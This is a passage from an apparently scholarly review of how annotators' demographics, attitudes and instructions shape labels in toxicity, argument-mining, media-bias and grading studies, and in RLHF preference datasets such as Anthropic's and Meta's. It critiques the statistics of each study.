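Some disagreement in the second study does not follow any grouping of the annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for posts whose ratings form separate clusters, then searched for a group of at least three annotators whose ratings formed a single cluster. Some posts had no such group. For instance, if two people choose 1, two choose 3 and two choose 5, any three of them will be divided. In datasets with 70 or more ratings per item, every item had such a group, so six ratings may be too few.

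Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also tested whether demographic groups were more or less divided internally than random groups of the same size. In the data from Sap and colleagues, only gender gave a significant result, with scores of 0.09 for men and −0.24 for women. By the published formula, a negative score means women were less divided among themselves than random groups, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos explain it as meaning the opposite. Sap and colleagues had found no significant gender difference in the second study's ratings, so gender may have affected how much people disagreed more than how severely they judged.

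### Perspective API in October 2021

Sap and colleagues also examined whether toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API follow some annotators' ratings more closely than others'. They obtained scores for the 571 posts in October 2021, divided the annotators into high and low scorers on each attitude, and compared each group's ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the correlation between Perspective's scores and racism ratings was 0.29 among annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 among those who scored low.

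This is weak evidence of a difference. The p-value was 0.056, and Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot. They made 80 comparisons of this kind, and about eight would fall below p = 0.10 by chance alone. Twenty did, so some of the differences are probably real, but this one may not be.

Sap and colleagues suggest that the system underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people with racist beliefs do. A correlation can't show underestimation, because it would stay the same if every system score were 0.3 higher. The correlation could also be weaker for people who scored low on racist beliefs because they called nearly all the anti-Black posts very racist, so their ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The evidence is better for posts in African American English, where the correlation between the system's scores and racism ratings was 0.22 higher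 for women than for men (p < 0.001).

These results apply to one version of a system that kept changing. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the system, retrained the model without numbering the versions. It cites a 2023 study that rescored a set of prompts with a later version and found that 49% fewer were labeled toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts so that research can continue, but these can't show how the 2021 version behaved.

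Hartmann and colleagues also conclude that outsiders can't tell whether Jigsaw's system flags African American English too often because of the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. It publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let annotators apply the label if either condition was met.

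### Effects that recur and effects that don't

*Who and What?* tested how well the effects of annotators' characteristics and of the texts' wording hold up in four other datasets. Its models gave each annotator and each text a separate baseline and shrank weak or uncertain effects toward zero. An effect "survived" if its 90% interval excluded zero.

In the most favorable test, the researchers randomly split the annotators of D3CODE, the dataset from 21 countries, into two halves and modeled each half separately. Roughly half of the surviving effects appeared in both, including the effect of "care", the moral value of protecting vulnerable people from harm. An effect that appeared in only one half may still be real, since a borderline effect can easily pass a strict threshold in one half and miss it in the other.

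Much less carried over between datasets with different texts, annotators and guidelines. The researchers compared offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, a US dataset, with hate-speech ratings from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The only surviving effect the two shared was that of the number of negative words in a text.

No annotator characteristic remained a predictor of the ratings by itself in either dataset, not even political ideology in the hate-speech corpus. In that corpus, ideology mattered in combination with age. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Sap and colleagues likewise found their clearest effects after separating posts by type, so looking for one general effect of ideology may miss real differences.

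Kumar and colleagues modeled three parts of their toxicity dataset, and two attitudes remained in the models for all three: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are opinions about the post being rated, so they come close to restating the toxicity rating and reveal little about values the annotator held beforehand.

### Different tasks, different demographic effects

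Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, created POPQUORN to compare demographic effects across tasks. They recruited 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race, and gave different people different tasks. Some rated how offensive Reddit comments were and others rated the politeness of work emails, both on a five-point scale. A third group answered reading questions by highlighting words in a passage, and received a score from 0 to 1 for how well these matched the accepted answer. (A fourth rewrote emails to make them more polite.)

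| Difference in average score | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black compared with Asian | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| White compared with Asian | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Over 65 compared with youngest group | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.01 (n.s.) |
| College degree compared with high school | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.15 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
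| Graduate degree compared with high school | 0.05 (n.s.) | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Education made a clear difference to politeness ratings but not to offensiveness ratings. White annotators gave lower offensiveness ratings and higher politeness ratings than Asian annotators. Differences between groups do not necessarily reflect different values. The reading questions, for example, have right answers, and Pei and Jurgens connect the gaps between groups on those questions to unequal access to education.

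Many of these differences are less certain than they first appeared. Pei and Jurgens accounted for some texts being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter. *Who and What?* repeated the offensiveness analysis with a baseline for each annotator, and no demographic effect remained significant. The estimated difference between Black and Asian annotators was still about 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The original analysis had treated about 50 ratings from one person almost as if they came from 50 people. With only 262 annotators, the data are compatible with either a large difference or none.

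*Who and What?* did not repeat the politeness analysis, which has the same weakness. If its standard errors grew by the same factor, the effect of a college degree would still be significant, but the difference between men and women would not. Even significant effects may be small. Hu and Collier found that demographics explain 2.9% of the variance in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in its politeness ratings.

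### What a rule might have changed

Sap and colleagues asked everyone the same opinion questions, and so did Pei and Jurgens within each task. D3CODE varied its instructions by showing half the participants a definition, but the models in *Who and What?* don't account for who saw it. Strong attitude effects under an opinion question therefore don't prove that giving annotators rules would remove those effects.

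Defining "racist" would help if annotators rated the post about white history month differently only because they meant different things by the word. But if they disagree about whether the post demeans Black people, defining a racist post as one that demeans a racial group could leave the effect of annotators' attitudes as large as before.

Sap and colleagues acknowledge that detailed definitions, which many hate-speech datasets use, could reduce the variation they found. They add that researchers have still found bias against African American English in some of those datasets. Definitions therefore don't guarantee fair labels, but the bias could come from the definitions, the choice of texts or the annotators' attitudes.

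Separating these causes requires an experiment that varies the instructions and measures the annotators' attitudes, as Sap and colleagues began to do in 2019 by telling some annotators about a tweet's dialect. Researchers could do this by adding a second random group to the 15-post study, which would rate the same posts under written rules and complete the same attitude scales. With about 640 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a change from −0.57 to −0.45 in the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings.

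## Experiments that vary guidelines and annotator groups together

One claim is that annotators' attitudes shape labels mainly when instructions leave room for judgment. To test this, researchers have to give every group of annotators the same set of guidelines and check whether the gap between the groups' labels changes from one guideline to another.

If the claim is right, a rule that settles most cases should shrink the gap, as it did in the invented example of blunt and gentle chatbot replies. If the gap stayed the same or grew, that would be evidence against the claim. Finding no gap under a vague instruction would be weaker evidence against it, because the claim is only that room for judgment is necessary for attitudes to affect labels, not that it is sufficient. For example, liberals and conservatives have no obvious reason to disagree about whether a photo is blurry, however vaguely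 the guidelines define "blurry".

To find out whether a guideline changes the gap between annotator groups, researchers need to test the change itself. A 5-point gap may be statistically significant under one guideline and a 3-point gap not significant under another, even though the 2-point difference could easily be chance. Before looking at the gaps, researchers also need to judge how much room each guideline leaves for interpretation. Otherwise they can explain any large gap by saying that the guideline must have been vague.

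### Four definitions of an argument

Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, tested four guidelines with each of four groups of annotators: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Argument mining means using computers to find arguments in text. They recruited 1,013 people in the United States through Prolific and used 600 sentences from web documents, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage.

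Each annotator received one randomly chosen guideline and about ten sentences. Every combination of guideline and group had between 61 and 66 annotators, and each sentence received one label from each combination, or 16 in all. The guidelines came from four earlier projects, and Jakobsen and colleagues adapted them for the same sentences. The table lists the guidelines from fewest to most requirements, with p-values for differences between groups in how often they used each label.

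| Guideline | What a sentence must do to count | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Express an opinionated claim, whatever its relation to the topic | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Stance | Clearly support or oppose something about the topic | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 | n.s. |
| Reasoning | Give evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | ≤ 0.0001 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Evidence | Give evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.0001 |

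The claim guideline had the fewest requirements and was the only one without a significant group difference. Under the other three, men counted more sentences than women, conservatives counted more than liberals, and conservative men counted the most. If fewer requirements leave more room for judgment, this result contradicts the prediction that more room for judgment produces larger group differences.

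The contrast is less firm than it looks in the table, because Jakobsen and colleagues tested each guideline separately and didn't test whether the gaps changed between guidelines. The claim and evidence guidelines are the easiest to compare, since both asked for a yes or no. (The other two also asked whether an argument was for or against, so groups could differ in the direction they saw.) With 1,200 labels from liberals and 1,200 from conservatives under each guideline, a gap has to reach about 4 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level and about 7 to reach p = 0.001. The published p-values would therefore fit a gap of just under 4 points with the claim guideline and 7 points with the evidence guideline, and a 3-point difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance.

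These tests also ignore that each person contributed about ten labels, which makes the differences look more certain than they are, and that all groups labeled the same sentences, which has the opposite effect. Jakobsen and colleagues released the individual labels, so other researchers could run a test that accounts for both.

Another reason to doubt that the groups agreed under the claim guideline is that the tests compare only how often each group used a label. Two groups can each accept half the sentences while choosing different halves. Agreement between the groups was low under this guideline, which Jakobsen and colleagues call counterintuitive. They also trained classifiers on about 17,000 other sentences from the same corpus and compared the predictions with each group's labels. For one classifier, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) ranged from 0.58 for conservative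 men to 0.63 for liberal men under the claim guideline. Under each of the other guidelines, the range was only 0.03. Conservative men may thus have had a somewhat different idea of a claim, even though they found about as many claims as the other groups.

A pilot on Mechanical Turk shows how easily the habits of a few annotators can look like a group difference. The researchers couldn't balance the numbers of annotators, and a single liberal woman labeled all 600 sentences under the evidence guideline. Averaged over the guidelines, men accepted about 46% of the sentences, while liberal women accepted 71% and conservative women 64%. In the main study, by contrast, men accepted more than women under three of the four guidelines. The main study had more than 60 people in each combination of guideline and group, so individual quirks could affect its results much less.

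### Complexity, content or compliance

Jakobsen and colleagues considered whether the more demanding guidelines produced larger gaps because complex tasks contain more ambiguous cases, in which annotators fall back on intuition. They rejected this explanation because agreement and classifier performance did not follow the order of complexity, and because one group, conservative men, stood out throughout.

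They concede, however, that complexity may explain how often the groups accepted sentences, which is the measure in the table. The number of significant differences also rises with the number of requirements, from none to two to three, so their experiment doesn't rule out complexity as a cause of these differences.

The number of requirements in a guideline is also a poor measure of how much judgment it leaves to annotators, because a requirement can settle one question and raise another. Once a guideline demands evidence that "clearly" supports a position, annotators no longer have to wonder whether a bare opinion counts, but they must decide what evidence is and when its support is clear. In the project that supplied the reasoning guideline, two experts reached a kappa of 0.72, while two non-experts reached only about 0.4, so applying the written definition evidently still depended a good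 deal on knowledge or experience.

Agreement between annotators is no better as a measure of how much room a question leaves for judgment. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) compared how Democrats, Republicans and independents answered three questions about social media comments on COVID-19 vaccination. Party affiliation was significantly associated with their labels for a comment's subject (p < 0.001), which the researchers describe as the subjective question, but not with their labels for vaccination status or regret. This fits the claim that groups differ more where they have room for judgment. But annotators also agreed most about the subject, with a kappa of 0.51 compared with 0.43 and 0.45 for the other two questions. Using agreement to measure room would therefore have predicted the political difference on one of those questions instead.

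The kind of judgment a guideline requires may matter more than the number of judgments. The claim guideline showed annotators the topic but didn't require them to consider it, so they could recognize an opinion about the minimum wage without thinking about the issue itself. The other guidelines required them to judge whether a sentence was relevant to the topic and, in two cases, whether it offered real support. Jakobsen and colleagues expected politics to matter partly because people may judge an argument by how they feel about its conclusion. If this hypothesis is right, a gap between groups appears when annotators have to judge politically charged content, even if the guideline is long and detailed.

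One sentence in the dataset read "The White House proposed to increase minimum wages to $10.10." Under the reasoning guideline, the liberal man and the liberal woman both said it was not an argument, while both conservatives labeled it an argument in support. Under the evidence guideline, all four annotators said it was not an argument. Four people per guideline are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the example shows how a report of a political event might look like advocacy to some readers.

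The overall pattern is harder to explain by annotators' agreement with the arguments. If annotators favored arguments they liked, conservatives should have accepted more arguments against a higher minimum wage and fewer in favor. Instead they accepted more sentences overall. That could happen if the sample contained many more conservative arguments, but it looks more like a lower threshold for calling something an argument. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why age mattered. A simple check would compare the gap on sentences about the minimum wage with the gap on sentences about cloning, and separate the arguments for each side, but Jakobsen and colleagues report neither comparison.

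They mention another possibility, based on psychological research suggesting that conservatives may be more reluctant to follow complex guidelines. An annotator who skips a requirement will accept more sentences, as conservative men did. The gap would then come from annotators ignoring a rule rather than from the rule being unclear about a case. Nobody measured how closely the annotators followed the guidelines, so this too is a guess. If it is correct, a developer couldn't fix the problem by making the rule more precise, because those annotators wouldn't apply it.

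### Three concepts of media bias

The human experiment in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* varied the content and length of definitions separately. Each of 354 people in the United States rated six of 300 news articles for four kinds of bias. For each kind, the researchers wrote definitions based on three concepts. Linguistic bias, for instance, could mean loaded word choice, grammar that hides who was responsible, or demeaning labels. Each definition came in a short version with one example and a long version with three. Participants received one randomly chosen definition of each kind of bias, and saw either only short versions or only long ones.

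They rated the articles from 1 to 6. This table shows how much the choice of concept mattered, and how well people agreed when they used the same definition:

| Kind of bias | Largest difference between concepts | Variance explained by concept | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.84 points | 4.4% | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.34 points | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| Context | 0.21 points | 0.4% | 0.18 |
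| Political | 0.19 points | 0.3% | 0.56 |

The average ratings in the text imply a difference of 0.80 for linguistic bias, but the researchers' table gives 0.84. An article got the highest ratings for linguistic bias when the definition was about word choice and the lowest when it was about demeaning labels. This makes sense, because loaded words are more common in news articles than demeaning labels. Participants apparently responded to the definition, not just to a general impression of the article.

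Definition length had a significant effect only for linguistic bias, where long definitions raised the average from 3.24 to 3.50. They also raised agreement slightly, from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.40. This is consistent with the large effect of detailed rules in the Röttger experiment, because the researchers deliberately kept borderline cases and counterexamples out of the long definitions, so that these would explain the same concept without changing anyone's interpretation. Annotators most need guidance on borderline cases, and a longer description of loaded language still doesn't tell them how many loaded words make an article biased.

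Every condition in the experiment left considerable room for judgment. The question began "In my opinion, this article contains", which invites participants to give their own view even though they have just read a definition. Röttger and colleagues warned against this kind of mixture. The overall alpha was 0.39, but this makes the definitions look more effective than they were, since it partly reflects that people saw more context bias than gender bias. Within three of the four kinds of bias, alpha was below 0.20.

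### How small is the effect of politics?

The researchers report that the effects of political orientation and gender attitudes were within 0.10 points of zero for every kind of bias, although the claim would lead one to expect politics to matter with so much room. They based this on an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, whereas an ordinary test can only fail to find one.

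However, they don't say how large a difference in politics the 0.10-point limit applies to. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). If the limit applies to one step, people at opposite ends could differ by as much as 0.70 points. If it applies to one standard deviation, which is 2.28 steps, they could differ by up to about 0.31 points.

The 0.10-point bound almost certainly doesn't apply to the whole political scale, because the experiment was too small to establish a bound that tight. Each kind of bias received 2,124 ratings, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the two ends of the scale would be about 0.10 points, too large for an equivalence test to place that difference within 0.10 points of zero. On either of the other readings of the bound, the gap between the most liberal and most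 conservative participants could exceed the effect of the concept for political and context bias.

The true uncertainty is even larger, because the models allowed for some articles being more biased than others but not for some people seeing more bias everywhere. The original POPQUORN analysis had the same weakness. The researchers explain that each participant saw only one definition of each kind of bias, so personal baselines would be hard to separate from the effects of definitions. But about 59 people used each definition, which should be enough to estimate how much people given the same definition differ. The effect of concept on linguistic bias is strong enough to remain after correcting for these differences, but the small effects for political and context bias may not be.

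An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out, as in the 15-post study, where conservatives were more lenient about some posts and stricter about others. The 300 articles came from outlets on the left, center and right. Conservatives may have seen more bias than liberals did in articles from the left and less in articles from the right. The researchers report no test of whether the effect of politics depended on the outlet's leaning.

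The most relevant test of the claim about room for judgment would be whether politics mattered less under some definitions than others. The researchers don't report that test, but they found that the effect of gender attitudes hardly varied with the concept.

### Small group differences, large individual ones

The participants would not have been interchangeable even if politics had no effect. Two people who applied the same definition to the same article gave ratings 1.36 points apart on average. If each step on the political scale changed ratings by 0.10 points, the most that the equivalence test allows under any interpretation, two randomly chosen participants would differ by about a quarter of a point because of politics, and politics would explain about 2% of the variance in ratings.

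No annotator rated the same article twice, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people and how much came from each person's inconsistency.

Other datasets combine low agreement with weak group differences. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. Alpha was only 0.24, but demographic characteristics did little to predict the ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey on annotator disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members.

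Annotators' attitudes toward the subject of a task may predict their labels better than demographics do. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), the difference between men and women was not significant after correction for multiple tests. But annotators who scored higher on scales of social dominance (a preference for hierarchy between groups) and neosexism labeled fewer texts as sexist. Those with high authoritarianism scores labeled more texts as sexist, as did those with very high scores, though the latter effect was not significant. A project that checked only for a gender gap might have missed the effect of attitudes.

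The same mistake is possible with preference data. If liberal and conservative raters choose a chatbot's blunter answer equally often, this doesn't show that the guidelines determined their choices. Raters may have relied on personal tastes that have little to do with politics. A preference model trained on their choices would then partly reflect those particular raters' tastes, even if the pool was politically balanced.

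### Telling annotators who wrote the post

Some instructions change what annotators know about a text instead of defining a category. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. A control group of 110 people saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw a computer's estimate of its dialect, and 81 saw the writer's likely race. Each tweet received five labels in each condition. For tweets in African American English, the answers were:

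| | Control | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to me: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to me: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only information about race significantly changed how offensive people personally found the tweets. So similar people can answer even an opinion question differently when the instructions add context.

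Besides supplying context, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave the suffix "-ass" as an example of something harmless in African American English. Workers in these two conditions therefore had both a fact about the writer and a partial rule for using it, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also suggest that some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

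Each condition had its own set of workers, but the published account doesn't report whether they were assigned randomly. The groups had similar shares of white workers, between 72% and 77%. Workers could also give their political leaning, but the results don't compare liberals with conservatives. Such a comparison would directly test how guidance and attitudes combine. Any gap between liberals and conservatives should shrink if everyone accepted the guidance, but it could grow if liberals accepted it and conservatives ignored it.

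These labels affect the classifiers trained on them. The researchers trained a classifier on the Davidson corpus, whose annotators had no information about dialect. The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that the corpus did not label offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in dialects associated with white Americans.

### Grading with and without a rule

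The closest tests of the claim come from schools. Teachers who grade a text are also labeling it, either by impression or by a rule. Researchers can vary the rule and the student's apparent background while measuring the teachers' attitudes.

David Quinn, an education researcher, describes one such experiment in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He had 1,549 US teachers grade a short text about a weekend, supposedly written by a second-grade boy. Some teachers read a version that named the boy's brother Dashawn, which suggested a Black author, and others read one that named him Connor, which suggested a white author. Teachers first rated the text without criteria, on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level. They then rated it again using a rubric whose four levels described how well the writer recounted an event.

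On the vague scale, 35% of teachers rated the text at grade level or above when they thought the author was white, and about 30% did when they thought he was Black. With the rubric, about 37% put the text in one of the top two levels in either case. The gap disappeared with the rubric, which fits the claim, but with this many teachers the 4.7-point gap on the vague scale is only just distinguishable from chance.

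The rubric also dealt only with how well the boy told the story, while teachers using the vague scale could consider spelling, grammar or creativity. The rubric had fewer levels, and teachers always used it second. Quinn acknowledges that the different scales may have affected the result. The fixed order is less of a worry, because teachers who wanted to be consistent would have carried their first impression over to the rubric, which would have preserved the gap.

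Quinn also measured the teachers' racial attitudes, and those results don't support the claim. Teachers with more negative attitudes toward Black people did not show significantly more bias on either scale. Quinn measured attitudes with a question about how warmly teachers felt toward each group and an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how quickly people connect a group with words such as "competent". Only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the timed test, and Quinn notes that researchers dispute how well it measures an individual's attitudes, so the experiment may have missed a real connection. It shows that a gap in how teachers treat students can disappear when they use a rubric, but not that the gap came from the attitudes Quinn measured.

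In a French experiment, 631 teachers graded an essay with or without a rubric, and the student's name suggested either North African or French origin. Preliminary results in *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?* show no difference in grades by origin, so there was no gap for the rubric to remove. But teachers discriminated against students with North African names when they recommended an academic track and judged the students' potential. Both decisions require a prediction about the student, whereas the grade is about an essay the teacher has just read.

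In *Objective assessment criteria reduce the influence of judgmental bias on grading*, Peter, Karst and Bonefeld (2024) asked trainee teachers in Germany to count the errors in a third-grader's dictation and grade it from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The student was called either Emre, a Turkish name, or Lukas. Some trainees received a table that converted the number of errors into a grade, and the others had no grading rule. Afterward, all the trainees took an implicit association test about the performance of Turkish and German people.

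Without the table, trainees with negative associations toward Turkish people gave Emre worse grades than Lukas. Trainees with roughly neutral associations did not grade the two differently. With the table, the name made no difference for either group. The table also changed the influence of attitudes (p = 0.029), an effect the study of arguments did not test for.

This is the most direct support for the claim, but it is not strong. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.058. Peter and colleagues recruited 188 people and analyzed 157. The 31 they excluded included 20 who received the table but did not use it, about one in five of those who received it, so the result describes the effect of following the rule rather than of being given it.

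The trainees who used the table also had almost nothing to decide. It assigned the worst grade, a 6, to any dictation with more than 16 errors, and this one had 30. The average grade was 4.02 without the table and 5.86 with it, so nearly everyone who used the table gave a 6, which left little variation for attitudes to influence. A rule that decides a case this clearly should reduce variation whatever the graders believe.

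Neither the student's name nor the trainees' associations affected how many errors they counted, which suggests that attitudes don't easily influence such a simple task. But no one's grade in this experiment depended on a single error, so a trainee inclined to be harder on Emre had no reason to look for another one. A dictation with 16 or 17 errors would be a harder test, because the grade could then depend on whether a badly formed letter counts as a mistake, and a table of grades doesn't settle that.

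## Preference data collected from similar raters under different instructions

Instructions could matter as much for raters who compare chatbot answers as they do for people who label tweets or grade essays. No published study appears to have randomly assigned these raters to different guidelines and trained a preference model on each group's choices. The closest randomized experiment used routes in a driving game. The best-known datasets of chatbot answers, from Anthropic and Meta, contain choices made under different instructions, but the conversations changed along with the instructions.

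### Different questions about the same routes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of short routes in a game where a car crosses a grid to make a delivery. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one point and reaching the destination adds 50. Everyone learned this scoring before comparing routes. The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

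The last two questions can have different answers. Suppose one route takes three moves away from the destination and picks up three coins, while another takes three moves toward it. The first route has the better score so far, 0 points against −3, but its driver now needs six more moves than the other to finish and will end up 3 points behind.

When people were asked about immediate outcomes, their choices more closely followed the score so far (p < 0.05), though the effect was small. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people asked only for their preference already tended to judge the quality of the decisions.

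Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used each group's choices to learn a reward function, which plays the same role as a preference model, and used it to control the car. For each of the two pointed questions, they used a learning method that assumed people had judged by that question's criterion. The car drove almost optimally more often when the method was applied to choices from the pointed question than to choices from the neutral one. Everyone had learned the same scoring, so the groups had no reason to disagree about what the car should achieve. A developer can therefore misread people's goals by assuming that they answered a different question from the one they saw.

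Wording can also have unplanned effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the car to a random place, one group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this question to draw attention to where the car ended up and the points it had scored. It did so only slightly, but it significantly shifted choices toward the route with better decisions.

Training people had a larger effect than rewording the question. Groups of ten each learned to calculate one of the two criteria, practiced with feedback and then followed it much more closely than an untrained group (p < 0.01 for both). When other participants received the same training but judged routes in a new game, with a spaceship and different rewards, only training on the simpler criterion, the score so far, still had an effect. People who had learned the harder criterion reported more trouble concentrating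 and applying it. Even without training, people's choices shifted when the screen displayed a number for each route that nobody had told them to use, so an interface can influence choices as an instruction does.

These results are better evidence that instructions can change a learned reward function than of how much they usually change it. The question and training experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests compared individual choices, so they don't fully account for each person having made many choices. Routes in the game also had a correct score that everyone knew, unlike answers about abortion or a breakup. Because the researchers gave everyone the same goal, the experiment can't show what happens when raters' own values differ.

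### More guidance for the same annotators

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from Skywork AI, describes a test with ordinary chatbot answers. The same annotators labeled three different sets of comparisons with a similar mix of tasks and level of controversy. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw notes that described the task, listed the qualities a good answer should have, and gave guidelines. For the third, they followed a full protocol that let them use search engines and other chatbots.

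The researchers trained a reward model with each set and averaged its scores on several benchmarks. A model trained on the starting data alone scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 with the addition of the labels made without guidance, to 72.1 with those made with notes, and to 74.2 with those made under the full protocol.

The notes, which included the guidelines, therefore added 0.7 points. Reward models trained on the three sets before this test had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain is hardly more than the differences between the sets themselves. The larger gain under the full protocol is more convincing, but someone who looks up whether an answer is true is partly correcting factual errors. A benchmark score also measures only how often a model picks the answers that the benchmark's creators consider better, not which values it has learned.

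These labels are only loosely "human preferences." A language model wrote the guidelines separately for each comparison, so any values in them came from that model and from whoever trained and prompted it. Under the full protocol, annotators could also ask other chatbots, whose opinions may have influenced theirs.

### Helpfulness and harm in Anthropic's data

The most widely used public example of two sets of instructions is older and comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with Anthropic's models. In one, they asked for help with a task and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers then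 treated the other answer as the better one for training. They largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

Preference models trained on only one kind of conversation did "significantly worse than chance" on the other. A model that performs worse than chance has learned something relevant but applies it backward. Suppose the answer that does more of what the user asked is the better one in 70% of the helpfulness comparisons and the worse one in 70% of the harmlessness comparisons. A model that has learned to pick that answer will be right in 70% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 30% of the harmlessness comparisons.

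One rater with stable values could have made both sets of choices, by preferring full answers to questions about recipes and refusals to questions about robbing banks. Because the requests differed so much, the result can't show what the instructions contributed, let alone that they made people apply opposite values.

Even the helpfulness instructions linked to detailed guidance, with examples, telling crowdworkers that the AI should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A rater who followed this guidance would have agreed with the harmlessness data about the bank robbery. If the helpfulness conversations contained few such requests, the preference model had few examples from which to learn that part of the guidelines.

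The raters also differed somewhat. About 30 selected workers received the high-priority tasks, while a second, larger group mainly worked on provoking the model. In an anonymous survey, 35% of the larger group had no college degree, compared with 18% of the selected workers. Bai and colleagues say that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project.

Preference models trained on both kinds of conversation did well on both, and the largest models depended least on the exact mixture. When the researchers increased the weight of the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model and 1.5% for their largest. The researchers suggest that the models may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the answers accordingly. The models can do this only because the two kinds of conversation look different. If raters had judged identical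 conversations under both instructions, the models could only have learned a compromise between the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method for detecting hidden context on this combined dataset.

The labels may also reflect a few people's tastes, since about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data early in the project. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.26, slightly above the 0.20 of the opinion group in Röttger's hate-speech experiment. Bai and colleagues suspect that these comparisons were unusually hard. Even so, a preference model trained on this data would hardly have reproduced the researchers' own judgments. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training averaged out some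 of the crowdworkers' quirks and mistakes.

### Meta's two reward models

Meta gave its raters more direction. For *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote a prompt, compared two answers according to criteria that Meta supplied, and said how much better their choice was. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. This table shows how often each model picked the same answer as the raters:

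| | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, all pairs | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model, all pairs | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, "significantly better" pairs | 80.7% | 89.9% |
| Safety model, "significantly better" pairs | 64.6% | 94.3% |

Each model did best on its own kind of data, but the helpfulness model was less than two points behind the safety model on safety. Unlike Anthropic's models, neither fell below chance on the other's data, probably because Meta mixed the training data. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model got only about 10% of its data from helpfulness comparisons, which would explain why it transferred less well.

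Meta also tested some outside models on Anthropic's data, including SteamSHP-XL, which agreed with the raters on 66.8% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 34.2% of the harmlessness comparisons, well below chance. Meta's helpfulness model scored 72.0% and 71.0% on the same comparisons, so a single reward model can handle both kinds of conversation if its training covers both.

As in Anthropic's project, the two sets of instructions were used with different conversations. Meta told the safety raters to focus on adversarial prompts, which are meant to make a model misbehave. A difference between the models could therefore come from the guidelines, the prompts or the mixture of training data.

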